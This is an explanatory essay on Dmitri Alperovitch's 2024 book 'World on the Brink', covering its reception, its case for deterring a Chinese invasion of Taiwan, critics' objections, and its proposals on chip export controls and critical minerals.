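# The book "World on the Brink" (2024) and its strategy for deterring China

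## The book, its authors and its reception

*World on the Brink* is a book on American foreign policy by Dmitri Alperovitch, written with the journalist Garrett Graff. PublicAffairs published it in April 2024. Alperovitch argues that the United States and China are already in a second cold war, which he calls Cold War II and dates to about 2014. He thinks it could turn into a shooting war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. He therefore argues that the main purpose of American trade, industrial, military and foreign policy should be to deter China's leader, Xi Jinping, from invading by making an invasion look too damaging to China or too likely to fail. In an interview for CyberWire's *The Global Race for the 21st Century* (2024), Alperovitch said that he does not expect China to collapse as the Soviet Union did. The aim of his strategy is to keep China from dominating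 East Asia, and eventually the world, for as long as the rivalry lasts.

### Alperovitch, Graff and Silverado

Alperovitch left Moscow with his family in 1994, aged 13, and later studied computer science and information security at Georgia Tech. He became known for investigating computer network break-ins. In 2010, at the security company McAfee, he led the inquiry into Operation Aurora, a Chinese intrusion into Google and about two dozen other companies. The next year he published a report on Operation Shady RAT, a five-year campaign against at least 72 organisations, and he traced that campaign to China too. Late in 2011 he co-founded CrowdStrike, now one of the world's largest cybersecurity companies, and became its chief technology officer. CrowdStrike's best-known case was the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, which it traced to Russian intelligence.

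He was also a special adviser to the Department of Defense, sat on the Homeland Security Advisory Council, and was a founding member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major breaches. He was deputy chair of the board's review of a 2023 intrusion by Chinese hackers into Microsoft-hosted email accounts, including the US commerce secretary's. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards in January 2025.

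The hacking cases shaped Alperovitch's thinking about China. DomainTools, a security company, quotes a passage from the book about Night Dragon, a Chinese operation against Western oil and gas companies. The hackers adapted to every countermeasure, so blocking them one at a time could not solve the problem. Alperovitch writes that the challenge for the US government was "How do we stop China?", and that some of the answers were not technical. For some 15 years he has argued that America's problem is with four states (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) that use hacking to pursue their ordinary political aims, and that treating it as a "cyber problem" misses this. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, calls the argument compelling. He adds that it pushes readers away from defence and toward confrontation,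 and that scholars of international relations have good arguments against confrontation.

Alperovitch left CrowdStrike in 2020 and founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, with Maureen Hinman. Silverado dates its founding to 2020 (Silverado Policy Accelerator, 2025) and launched publicly on 24 February 2021 (Stewart, 2021). It began with three subjects: cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, and the overlap of economic and ecological risk. It now lists four: national security, trade and industrial security, energy and resource security, and cybersecurity and AI. Much of the book's economic programme, especially the part on minerals, falls in these areas.

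Graff is a journalist and historian who used to edit *Politico* magazine. His *Watergate: A New History* was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. He suggests on his website that he is best known for his oral histories, including *The Only Plane in the Sky*, about the September 11 attacks. The title page credits the book to Alperovitch "with" Graff. In the Washington Examiner's *Taking the China threat seriously means getting on a war footing now*, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns calls Alperovitch the primary author. The reviewer in The Bulwark's *How to Deter a Dragon* guesses that Graff deserves some credit for the research and the clear prose.

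### The Ukraine forecast

In December 2021, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Alperovitch explained in a Twitter thread why he expected war. He believed the Kremlin had already decided to invade and would do so in late January or possibly early February, according to *Why Putin Plans to Invade Ukraine*, the page for a Hidden Forces podcast on which he discussed the thread. In mid-December he put the odds at about 70%. By January he had raised them to 95% and expected the attack within two to three weeks, he said in The Record's *Why this threat intelligence expert believes cyberattacks aren’t Ukraine’s biggest concern*. Diplomacy had failed, Russia had sent forces into Belarus, and it had started to evacuate its embassy in Kyiv.

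The invasion began on 24 February 2022, shortly after the window he had predicted. He was right that Russia would rely mainly on ground troops, with cyberattacks playing at best a supporting part. He was less accurate about the plan, expecting the Russians to encircle Ukraine's forces in the east and not advance far beyond the Dnieper, the river that splits the country. Instead, a large Russian force came down the western bank toward Kyiv. Many specialists made similar mistakes. Michael Kofman, an expert on the Russian military, admits in Michigan Public's *Putinology* (2023) that analysts like him saw the war coming but misjudged its opening weeks.

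Alperovitch told CyberWire that Russia's invasion of Ukraine shocked him even though he had predicted it, and that the shock led to the book. After thinking about the war's causes, he concluded that the United States was heading for a similar and worse war over Taiwan. He believes that ego, a distorted view of history, worries about security and geography, and a sense of personal and national destiny drive both Putin and Xi. He also received an email from a Ukrainian living in Britain who had read his warnings and bought his family tickets out of Kharkiv about a week before Russian artillery wrecked their neighbourhood. Alperovitch says the warning about Ukraine came too late to stop anything, but he thinks Xi has not fully made up his mind about Taiwan and can still be deterred.

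### Taiwan's status

The dispute over Taiwan goes back to the Chinese civil war, which the Communists won in 1949. The defeated Nationalists withdrew to the island, and China's leaders still regard it as unfinished business, as New York Journal of Books' *World on the Brink* explains. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan but claims it, and has refused to rule out force. Taiwan has meanwhile become a democracy with its own army and currency, though most governments, including Washington, do not recognise it as a state. The United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979 and then ended its defence treaty with Taipei. It acknowledges, without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack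 on the island. The Act does not oblige the United States to fight, and presidents have mostly left open whether it would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. In *New book ‘World on the Brink’ argues U.S. failing to deter Chinese*, a PBS NewsHour interview by Schifrin, Sagalyn and Dodd, Alperovitch called the chance that a future president would order American forces to defend Taiwan "at best, a 50/50 proposition".

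### The book's structure

The book opens with a prologue about an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the days after the American presidential election of 2028. The history that follows includes Taiwan's, which many books on the rivalry between China and the United States leave out. Alperovitch starts his account of the two countries' relations with Woodrow Wilson, who let Japan take over Chinese territory after the First World War. He continues through the Chinese civil war and Richard Nixon's opening to Beijing, and blames Bill Clinton for helping China's economic rise. He credits Donald Trump's first administration with a harder line, which he thinks Joe Biden mostly kept.

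Two chapters then compare China and the United States. Alperovitch argues that China is weaker than it looks and that America is stronger than it looks. He expects China's population to fall by a hundred million by 2050, and he puts real estate at 30% of its economy, compared with a peak of 13% in the United States around the financial crisis. He counts innovation and the ability to attract immigrants among America's main strengths.

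The second half of the book is policy, in four chapters:

- "Enable Innovation" deals with semiconductors, skilled immigration and investment in new technology, along with tight controls on what China can buy. The goal is what Alperovitch calls unidirectional entanglement, meaning trade that leaves China dependent on the United States and its allies but not the reverse.
- "Defend Innovation" is about the defense industrial base, the companies and factories that produce a country's weapons. He wants cheaper weapons in larger numbers, and stronger action against the theft of intellectual property.
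- "Say Yes to Our Friends" covers alliances, and includes a proposed pact, the Treaty of Allied Market Economies, whose members would jointly punish economic coercion against any one of them.
- "Say No to Distractions" argues for doing less in Europe and the Middle East.

### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book, and the warmest tended to work in or around American national security. US Navy Commander Ryan Hilger, reviewing it for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, thought it should be "required reading across the Defense Department". Hachette Book Group quotes that line on its page for *World on the Brink* (2024). In *Tackling the China Challenge in a World on the Brink*, a review for the national security website The Cipher Brief, the CIA veteran and Asia expert Martin Petersen praised the book's lack of hype and gave it four trench coats out of four.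 But he had doubts about the scorecard chapters. He suspects that China will find ways around restrictions on high technology, and he has less faith than Alperovitch that America's strengths will last. Durns calls the book an "alarm bell", useful above all on neglected subjects such as rare earths.

Joshua Huminski, who runs national security programmes at the Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress, was just as keen in *Diplomatic Courier*. He called the policy section one of the most incisive he had read, but noticed that Alperovitch leaves American politics out entirely. The *Kirkus Reviews* reviewer gave the book a star and at first found its stress on computer chips "a stretch", but came round to it. *The Economist* listed the book among the best of 2024. Its reviewer thought the book's biggest contribution was to set a single, deceptively simple goal for American policy,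 which is to play for time.

Jessica Mathews wrote a neutral review of the book for *Foreign Affairs*. She was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace from 1997 to 2015, according to The New York Review of Books' *Jessica T. Mathews*. Some of the praise on the publisher's page warrants caution. One endorsement comes from James Litinsky, the chief executive of MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and would benefit from the minerals policy that Alperovitch recommends.

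The two most critical reviews make opposite objections. Harris is a fellow of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. He found the programme coherent and the case for a possible invasion convincing, but doubted that the United States could "win" everywhere Alperovitch wants it to without overstretching itself. The reviewer for The Bulwark, an American political magazine, accepted the danger from China and the need to rearm, but objected that Alperovitch would have the United States do too little in the rest of the world.

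### How much the forecast proves

Harris also complains that Alperovitch sometimes argues from his own standing. Alperovitch mentions phone calls with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and offers his Ukraine forecast as a reason to take his analysis seriously. Harris does not think this is entirely unfair, but he finds the book weakest where it asserts things without giving evidence. The publisher gives the forecast more prominence, opening its description of the book with it.

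Alperovitch's forecast was good, though he says that some people ridiculed him for it. Others saw the same danger. US intelligence had watched Russian troops return to the border in October and November 2021, as The Intercept (2022) reported, and that autumn it picked up signs that Putin wanted Kyiv, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Graff compiled *Politico*'s oral history of the officials involved, who could see the war "coming several months ahead of time", as Tooze puts it in *How Putin's war dawned*. Most of this intelligence was secret, but Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said publicly on 20 November that Russia was preparing to attack by the end of January or the beginning of February (Recorded Future, 2022), the same window that Alperovitch gave a month later. In *Caught off guard*, Michaels (2024) reviewed what think-tank analysts and academics in Germany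 published between November and the invasion, and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings.

A hypothetical example shows how much one correct prediction should count. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that Alperovitch judges autocrats better than the usual commentator. If a good judge had a 90% chance of predicting the invasion and an ordinary commentator had a 30% chance, his success raises the odds to 3 to 1. If there were already enough public warnings to give an ordinary commentator a 50% chance, the odds rise only to 1.8 to 1. Either way, the reader should trust him somewhat more than before. His later record also helps. In January 2025 he predicted that Israel would probably bomb Iran that year, and in February 2026 that the United States would go to war with Iran within the week, and both happened. But these are the predictions people remember, and his success rate can't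 be calculated without also counting the misses.

The bigger difficulty is that Taiwan requires a different sort of prediction. In Ukraine, Alperovitch was judging an army already in the field, weeks before it moved, and he thought the decision had been made. With Taiwan, he is judging what one man, Xi, may decide between about 2028 and 2032, and he says Xi is undecided. Skill in predicting the invasion of Ukraine does not guarantee skill in predicting Xi's decision. Some analysts objected to "Putinology" even for Russia, arguing that nobody can explain so large a country by studying its leader. Alperovitch's comparison also assumes that an account of Putin's motives can be applied to Xi.

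Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine undermines the argument that China won't attack Taiwan because doing so would be ruinous. Officials in Berlin told Michaels that they had expected the severe consequences to stop Moscow from openly invading. Petersen thinks many intelligence failures come from the same mistake, in which analysts dismiss an action because they decide it makes no sense for the other side. Only evidence about China and Taiwan can show whether Xi wants to attack and whether he thinks he could succeed.

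### How original it is

The Bulwark's reviewer sums up the book by saying that "what is original is not sound and what is sound is not original". The first half does not fit the rest of the review very well, because the idea the reviewer attacks hardest, that America should scale back elsewhere to concentrate on China, is not especially original. The reviewer traces it to Barack Obama's "pivot to Asia" and to the "Asia Firsters" of the mid-twentieth century.

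The second half is fairer. Alperovitch leans on earlier work, such as Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* on Chinese strategy, and his patient approach draws heavily on George Kennan's strategy of containing the Soviet Union. Huminski grants that the material is familiar but likes how Alperovitch presents it, while Harris thinks the warning about Taiwan goes against the prevailing mood in Washington. These judgements can be reconciled, because by 2024 it was conventional wisdom that China was America's main rival, but the claim that it would invade Taiwan within a few years was more contested.

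Whether a policy on chips or minerals works does not depend on who thought of it first. But if so much of the programme was already familiar in Washington, a lack of ideas probably did not hold it up. That makes Huminski's complaint about the missing politics more serious than he seems to intend. He thinks the government already has most of the tools Alperovitch wants it to use, but is not sure it can or will use them.

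## Why the book puts Taiwan first

Alperovitch believes that Taiwan is the only place where the United States and China are at all likely to fight. In ChinaTalk's *Cold War II Grand Strategy*, he told Jordan Schneider that the United States would not go to war over "some rocks in the South China Sea". If he is right, preventing a war over Taiwan would prevent any war between the two countries, which is why he wants it to come before everything else in American foreign policy.

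### Why Xi might invade

In The Cipher Brief's *The U.S., China and Avoiding World War III*, Alperovitch compared Xi to Putin, describing both as leaders without opposition who want to enlarge their countries themselves rather than leave the job to a successor. Xi often says that China cannot pass the Taiwan problem on to future generations. He will be 79 in 2032, and Alperovitch doubts that the Communist Party would choose a leader about to enter his eighties. Alperovitch therefore thinks the danger will be greatest between 2028 and 2032, after Xi has won another term in 2027.

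Many people in Washington have worried that China might invade Taiwan in 2027. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, explains in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Uniting America's National Powers to Prevent a War Over Taiwan* that Xi's generals had until 2027 to be able to invade if he ordered it. Xi set this deadline partly because he had little faith in them. Alperovitch also considers an invasion that year unlikely, and gives his reasons in *How China Might Invade Taiwan*, an episode of Silverado's podcast Geopolitics Decanted.

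Alperovitch's most concrete evidence is China's fleet. China is mass-producing roll-on/roll-off ships, which vehicles can drive onto and off, and building Yushen-class amphibious assault ships with decks for helicopters. Alperovitch says the only purpose of these ships is to take Taiwan. They suggest that Xi wants to be able to invade, but they don't prove that he has decided to. Alperovitch allows for this when he says that Xi wants to invade "or at least have that option".

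The comparison with Putin did not persuade Schneider. Putin used the wars in Chechnya to secure his power, and later fought in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria. Xi had bullied his neighbours and made gradual gains, but in more than ten years in power he had not started a war or seized even one island. Schneider wondered whether Xi had already shown what sort of leader he was.

Alperovitch agreed that Putin is much more of a gambler than Xi, but he thinks Xi gambles too. He pointed to Xi's confrontations with the Philippines and India, the zero-Covid lockdowns and the crackdown on China's technology companies. None of Putin's earlier wars came close to the scale of his 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Alperovitch thinks leaders who get away with small gambles go on to try bigger ones. He said seizing an island would be counterproductive and that Xi knows this.

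This is only a partial answer. Putin learned from his small earlier wars that he could use force and get away with it. The lockdowns and the crackdown show that Xi will accept heavy economic losses for a political aim, but they are weak evidence about whether he would risk a military defeat.

Templeman's 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, also casts doubt on the timetable. He argues that Xi has mostly continued the policy of his predecessor, Hu Jintao, which combined economic inducements for Taiwan with threats against independence. Chinese military activity near the island picked up after Tsai Ing-wen, whose party Beijing distrusts, became Taiwan's president in 2016, not when Xi took power in 2012. Templeman concludes that Beijing is reacting more to politics in Taipei and Washington than to Xi's personal timetable. He adds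 that Chinese leaders have a reason to exaggerate how urgently they want Taiwan, because doing so might discourage Americans from defending it.

According to Sun (2026) in *Strategic Stability without Illusions*, the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment found that China had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. An article in War on the Rocks finds no sign that Beijing has decided on a military solution. Sherry Hsiao's view is closer to Alperovitch's. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, she writes that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist rule in his lifetime.

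The 2028–2032 window assumes that Xi has a personal deadline for taking Taiwan. The evidence for a deadline is weaker than the evidence that he wants the island, though none of this proves that he will leave it alone.

### How an invasion would go

In the book's 2028 scenario, Chinese airborne troops first seize ports and airfields around Taiwan. Huge ships and heavy transport planes then bring in the main force, with armoured vehicles and supplies. Alperovitch considers the usual picture of a second D-Day on Taiwan's beaches a myth. When he visited the beaches, he found that troops landing there would mostly have nowhere to go, because the land behind the beaches is blocked by mountains, rivers and tunnels. The beaches are also small, and the water off them is shallow and rough. For about half the year, the weather makes the Taiwan Strait practically impassable to anything smaller than a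 large container ship. He told CyberWire that the beaches are "a distraction", and that the prologue covers China's plan but not Taiwan's response.

He supports this with Operation Causeway, an American plan from August 1944, two months after D-Day, to invade Taiwan, which Japan then ruled. The plan also concentrated on ports. Military planners wanted more than 300,000 troops, about twice as many as landed in Normandy, to defeat some 60,000 Japanese. One estimate put American casualties at 45,000. President Roosevelt and his commanders decided that this was too high and attacked Okinawa instead.

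Alperovitch contrasts the 45,000 casualties with the roughly 2,500 Americans lost on D-Day. That overstates the difference, since the first figure covers a whole campaign and the second a single day. His comparison of troop numbers is sounder. Taiwan now has about 100,000 active troops and a million reservists, though he rated the reservists poorly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*. China has not fought a war since 1979, and Taiwan has modern anti-ship missiles, drones and smart mines, which he thinks make the island much harder to invade than it was in 1944.

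Eyck Freymann, a China specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, agrees that an invasion would be extremely hard but is more doubtful about the airborne part. He told Kahl that the war in Ukraine showed how easily cheap missiles bring down planes and helicopters, and that Taiwan already knows which ports China would attack. Even if the landing went well, China would have to keep supplying its troops across the strait, and they could still lose. Alperovitch, who is gloomier, told Schifrin and colleagues that once China has established itself on the island "it's game over", so Taiwan has to sink the ships on the way.

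If an invasion is this difficult, Xi may be easier to deter, which helps Alperovitch's case. But the difficulty also gives Xi a reason to look for another way to take the island.

### What is at stake

Alperovitch begins with Taiwan's position in the middle of the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines that hems in China's navy. The strait to Taiwan's west is only about 300 feet deep, too shallow for submarines to hide in, but the water off its east coast is about 12,000 feet deep. He argues that with submarine bases on that coast, China could threaten American sea routes to Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and perhaps push the US Navy back to Hawaii. He expects China's neighbours would then defer to it, much as Central Asian countries do to Russia, but he does not expect China to go on to invade Japan. Templeman also thinks submarines based in eastern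 Taiwan would be a serious problem for the US Navy, and notes that about a fifth of world trade passes through the sea lanes around the island.

Another reason is semiconductors. Alperovitch says that Taiwan makes 40% of all the world's chips and 90% of the advanced ones. The 90% figure still holds. Templeman puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips at over 90%, and Freymann puts its share of the Nvidia chips used to train advanced AI models at 99%. The 40% figure is harder to check because Alperovitch does not specify whether he means units, factory capacity or revenue.

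AI has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan since the book came out. In December 2025, Taiwan's exports to the United States exceeded China's for the first time in many years, mostly because of demand for chips. Nvidia's next platform for running AI agents, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to Hsiao's article. AMD's competing system also depends on Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. Hsiao doubts that new American factories can make a real difference in time, because labour and water are in short supply.

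Alperovitch rejects the "silicon shield" argument that these factories protect Taiwan because China would not risk destroying them. He argues that Xi puts unification above the economy and is trying to make China self-sufficient in chips anyway. Hsiao's later report that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC, supports the second point. The factories may therefore do little to dissuade Beijing from attacking, even if they give Washington more reason to defend Taiwan.

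Alperovitch told CyberWire that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion in the first year, citing estimates he did not name. Much of that loss would come even if the United States stayed out, since the fighting could stop Taiwan's chip production and much of China's trade. Templeman cites a conservative estimate that losing Taiwan's technology industry would cost the United States alone $2 trillion.

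If the United States did fight, the war could turn nuclear. China has about 600 warheads, twice as many as it had a decade or so ago, and US intelligence expects it to have well over 1,000 by 2030. Alperovitch says nuclear powers have fought each other directly only once, when India and Pakistan clashed in Kashmir in 1999. He overlooks the border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, but both conflicts were tiny compared with a war over Taiwan.

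### The 5% argument

When Schneider asked whether overstating the risk could be dangerous, Alperovitch replied that even a 5% chance of invasion would oblige the United States to do everything it could to prevent one. By his figures, a 5% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $500 billion, not counting deaths, and that would justify a great deal of spending.

It does not justify "everything", because some measures could make war more likely. Templeman thinks that if the United States formally guaranteed Taiwan's defence, Beijing would conclude that it had lost any path to unification and would probably attack. Jennifer Kavanagh warns in her Brookings Institution brief, *A strategy for staying out* (2026), that China could match any increase in American military spending, leading to an arms race that might only raise the risk and cost of war. This objection applies less to Alperovitch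 than to some hawks, since he told ChinaTalk that he wants to spend the existing defence budget better, not enlarge it. But Kavanagh also doubts that shifting money within the budget would be enough.

A firm American promise to defend Taiwan could make an invasion less likely and still raise the chance of a war between the United States and China. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an invasion is 5% and the chance that the United States would then fight is 50%, the most that Alperovitch allows. The chance of a war between the two powers is then 2.5%. If the promise cut the chance of an invasion to 4% but raised the chance that the United States would fight to 90%, the chance of such a war would rise to 3.6%. The promise would have to cut the chance of an invasion to below about 2.8% to make such a war less likely.

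The 5% argument is a good reason to take Taiwan seriously, but it doesn't show which policies to adopt. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney, Harris and Chan (2022) look for a package of deterrents that would neither commit the United States to a great-power war nor abandon the island. Peter Harris, a co-author, later reviewed Alperovitch's book.

### Taiwan as the new West Berlin

Alperovitch's model for a successful policy is West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. He made the comparison in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Taiwan Is the New Berlin". In the summer of 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was pressing the Americans and their allies to leave West Berlin, and President Kennedy told the public to prepare for nuclear war. Then East Germany started building the Berlin Wall. Alperovitch says Kennedy was relieved, because Khrushchev would not build a wall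 if he meant to invade. With Berlin calmer, the two sides could eventually move on to arms control and the détente of the 1970s. Alperovitch wants a metaphorical wall across the Taiwan Strait, meaning defences strong enough to deter Beijing from ever trying to invade.

The book's comparison of Taiwan to Cold War Berlin has limits. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, fourteen months after the Wall went up, and Alperovitch traces it to the dispute over Berlin. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* warns that a rosy view of the Cold War can make people too confident that they can control a crisis. The Wall also solved a problem for the communist side by stopping East Germans from leaving, while better defences for Taiwan would bring Beijing no similar benefit. Kennedy also had troops in West Berlin and had publicly promised to defend it.

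In his review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Harris complains that Alperovitch does not properly acknowledge the scholars who warn against inflating Taiwan's importance to either country. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point to Alperovitch in 2025, warning that if Americans keep describing Taiwan as vital, China may call their bluff, and they will have to back down or fight a war they have not prepared for. Alperovitch answered that losing Taiwan would mean losing Asia. His answer explains why he thinks the stakes are high, but it does not address Lindsay's worry about whether the United States is ready.

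Kyle Balzer of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the stakes are even higher than the Berlin comparison implies. In *Taiwan Is No Berlin* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), he argues that West Berlin was mainly a symbol, and that NATO might have survived losing it and would have been easier to defend afterwards. Losing Taiwan, he argues, would make America's Asian allies harder to defend. Balzer is answering people who think Taiwan matters less than Berlin did, and he agrees with Alperovitch that the stakes are high. But if he is right, China also has more to gain from Taiwan than the Soviet Union had from West Berlin, and a stand-off over it may be harder to stabilise.

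### Containment and coexistence

Alperovitch is willing to coexist with the Chinese Communist Party. He told ChinaTalk that he differs in this from Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, who want victory over the Party. He thinks regime change is beyond America's power and would not solve the problem, since a nationalist government in Beijing would probably want Taiwan just as much. He wants to keep China inside the first island chain, and poorer and less powerful than the United States, for as long as necessary.

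Harris found the endgame unclear. In some places Alperovitch suggests that China might reform and become more benign, and in others that it might settle for a smaller role. The first Cold War ended only when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Harris wanted to know what would make this one different. Alperovitch's interviews only partly clear this up. In 2024 he told Schneider that a secure Taiwan could lead to a better relationship and closer economic ties. In 2025 he told Lindsay that the end state is "a continued fight", preferably without shooting.

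The two answers are compatible if relations can improve while the rivalry goes on, as they did in the 1970s. A deeper problem is that he says China wants Taiwan partly to break out of American containment, and then recommends containing China indefinitely. His strategy would therefore preserve one of the motives for the invasion it is meant to deter, and its success would depend on keeping the defences strong for decades.

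### A quarantine instead of an invasion

Freymann thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong crisis. *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, his April 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, begins with a scenario in which dozens of Chinese coast guard ships start "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships bound for Taiwan. Nearly all shipping companies and airlines comply at once, because they don't want to lose their vessels and insurers won't cover them if they resist. Soon almost everything travelling to or from Taiwan has to stop first in the Chinese province of Fujian.

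A blockade would rally other countries against China because it would be an act of war and would wreck supply chains across Asia. A quarantine would let trade continue at first, but Washington would have to choose between accepting Chinese control over Taiwan's trade and starting a confrontation that could set off a financial crisis. If Washington accepted, Beijing could tighten the controls later and eventually get the chip factories intact. In *Defending Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) therefore calls this kind of pressure the most likely and most dangerous path to a crisis.

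China has since taken steps in this direction. In June 2026 it sent ships east of Taiwan for what state media called a law-enforcement operation, after Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their maritime boundaries. The crews asked merchant ships where they had come from and where they were going, and claimed jurisdiction over them (Blanchard, *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*, 2026). Chinese state media said the patrol had inspected 198 vessels (MarineLink, *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated*, 2026). China announced another patrol on 4 July (Jackson and Blanchard, *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback*, 2026). Taiwan protested against a further patrol at the end of November, shortly after its local elections (gCaptain, *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol*, 2026). Questioning ships is a much milder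 step than making them stop in Fujian, but it asserts the authority China would need for a quarantine.

Alperovitch's military programme still matters if Freymann is right. A quarantine appeals to Beijing partly because an invasion looks so risky, and Freymann wants the United States to be able to defeat both an invasion and a blockade. Alperovitch is also familiar with the method, and describes how China took over much of the South China Sea in small steps. But anti-ship missiles are little use against a customs inspection, and a threat to ruin China's economy if it invades does not cover a quarantine. The Berlin comparison may fit this danger better than it fits the one Alperovitch has in mind. The first Berlin crisis began in 1948 when Stalin closed the land routes into the city, and the Americans and their allies broke that blockade by flying in supplies for 15 months. Freymann thinks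 that supplying Taiwan under a full blockade would be orders of magnitude harder.

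## Chips, minerals and the plan to control dependence

Alperovitch wants to use trade as well as weapons to deter Xi. He told CyberWire that if Xi sees the United States relying on China for semiconductors, minerals, solar panels, batteries and electric cars, he may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that Americans could not afford to fight. Xi would then expect Japan and Australia to stay out too, leaving Taiwan on its own. Alperovitch proposes unidirectional entanglement, which would leave only China dependent.

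### How dependence could deter Xi

Xi would have less reason to expect America to stay out of a war if it no longer needed Chinese goods, and he would have more to lose by starting one if China needed American and allied goods. Alperovitch therefore opposes ending all trade with China, and he is happy for Americans to keep buying Chinese toys. He told ChinaTalk that a complete break is impossible given how much the two countries trade, that allies would not join it, and that it would leave Washington with no leverage.

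He cares most about AI, biotechnology, space and green energy, which he expects to determine the course of the century. Success in these fields depends on semiconductors and critical minerals. In 2024 he thought the United States was ahead in AI and space, badly behind in green energy, and "in terrible shape" on minerals.

The threat to stop selling to China is the weaker part of this argument. If Xi puts unification above the economy, as Alperovitch argues when he rejects the "silicon shield", the prospect of losing imported chips may not stop him. Reducing America's dependence avoids this problem because it makes American intervention more believable, however much Xi values the economy. Alperovitch argues in defence that nobody knows what will be enough to change Xi's mind, so the United States has to try military and economic pressure together.

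### Cutting off the machines

American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the world's chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Alperovitch's plan depends on this chokepoint and has four steps:

1. The three countries stop selling chipmaking machines to China. They also stop supplying parts and servicing the machines it already has.
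2. Chinese factories can't keep their machines running, and the country's chip industry "will collapse, effectively".
3. China has to buy its chips from the United States, Taiwan and other suppliers.
4. The United States stops buying Chinese chips, so only China is left dependent.

Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that the ban should cover every Chinese chip factory, including those that make old and simple chips. The factories would get no machines, chemicals, masks (the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern) or photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer). China would have to rebuild the whole supply chain by itself, which no country has done. He thinks that would take decades, though in Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'* he said, a little more cautiously, "well over a decade, if not more".

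China has made more advanced chips with older machines than many Americans expected. Chipmakers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study comparing today's export controls with those of the Cold War, reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before ASML's best. TSMC was at 3 nanometres by then, and far more of SMIC's chips came out unusable. Alperovitch (2026) told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* that nobody should have been surprised, since TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet machines in 2019. He wants to ban these older machines as well.

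A ban on new sales would not be enough, because Chinese companies have stockpiled machines. Servicing therefore matters a great deal, and Washington does not control it. The United States has asked ASML to stop maintaining its machines in China, but the company's contracts require it to keep doing so. Japan has resisted limits on its chemical exports. The plan needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to accept large losses to help deter a war they may think unlikely.

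### Older chips

Alperovitch thinks Washington focuses too much on advanced chips and too little on foundational ones, which he says all electronics require. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, provided little money for foundational chips. In his testimony, he said China already has more chipmaking capacity than any other country, including Taiwan and South Korea. It aims to supply 80% of its own market and 56% of the world's by 2030. He expects it to use the same state support it gave to steel, solar panels and electric cars.

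The market for older chips is moving in China's favour. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, expects TSMC and Samsung to stop making them within two or three years, because advanced chips earn more and cheap Chinese competition is reducing profits on older ones. He thinks countries such as Singapore will fill the gap. Replacing old chips with new ones is often impractical, since makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices would have to redesign their products and have them certified again. Some military equipment needs older chips because they better withstand harsh conditions.

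If China dominated this market, it could answer American controls on advanced chips by withholding the simple chips that American factories need. Alperovitch compares this to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that carries much of the world's oil. He proposes a tariff on the Chinese chips inside finished products, because an ordinary chip tariff would miss most of them, which enter the United States inside washing machines and cars. He also wants the government to watch for early signs that China is building too much capacity.

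### Taiwan's factories

Quartz asked Alperovitch how sanctions would work if China invaded Taiwan. He said the United States should deny China chipmaking equipment and tell Beijing in advance that it would never get working factories from TSMC, even if American forces stayed out. Somebody could sabotage the machines, or foreign suppliers could stop sending parts and chemicals. He also said the United States should help build factories elsewhere, so that the world relies less on Taiwan. He counts $1.2 trillion in public and private commitments to chipmaking outside China.

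Alperovitch's last measure is a threat to stop China from buying chips anywhere in the world after an invasion. The United States would use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Since every chipmaker uses some American equipment or designs, he argues that the rule could cover every chip. The United States used a similar control against Russia.

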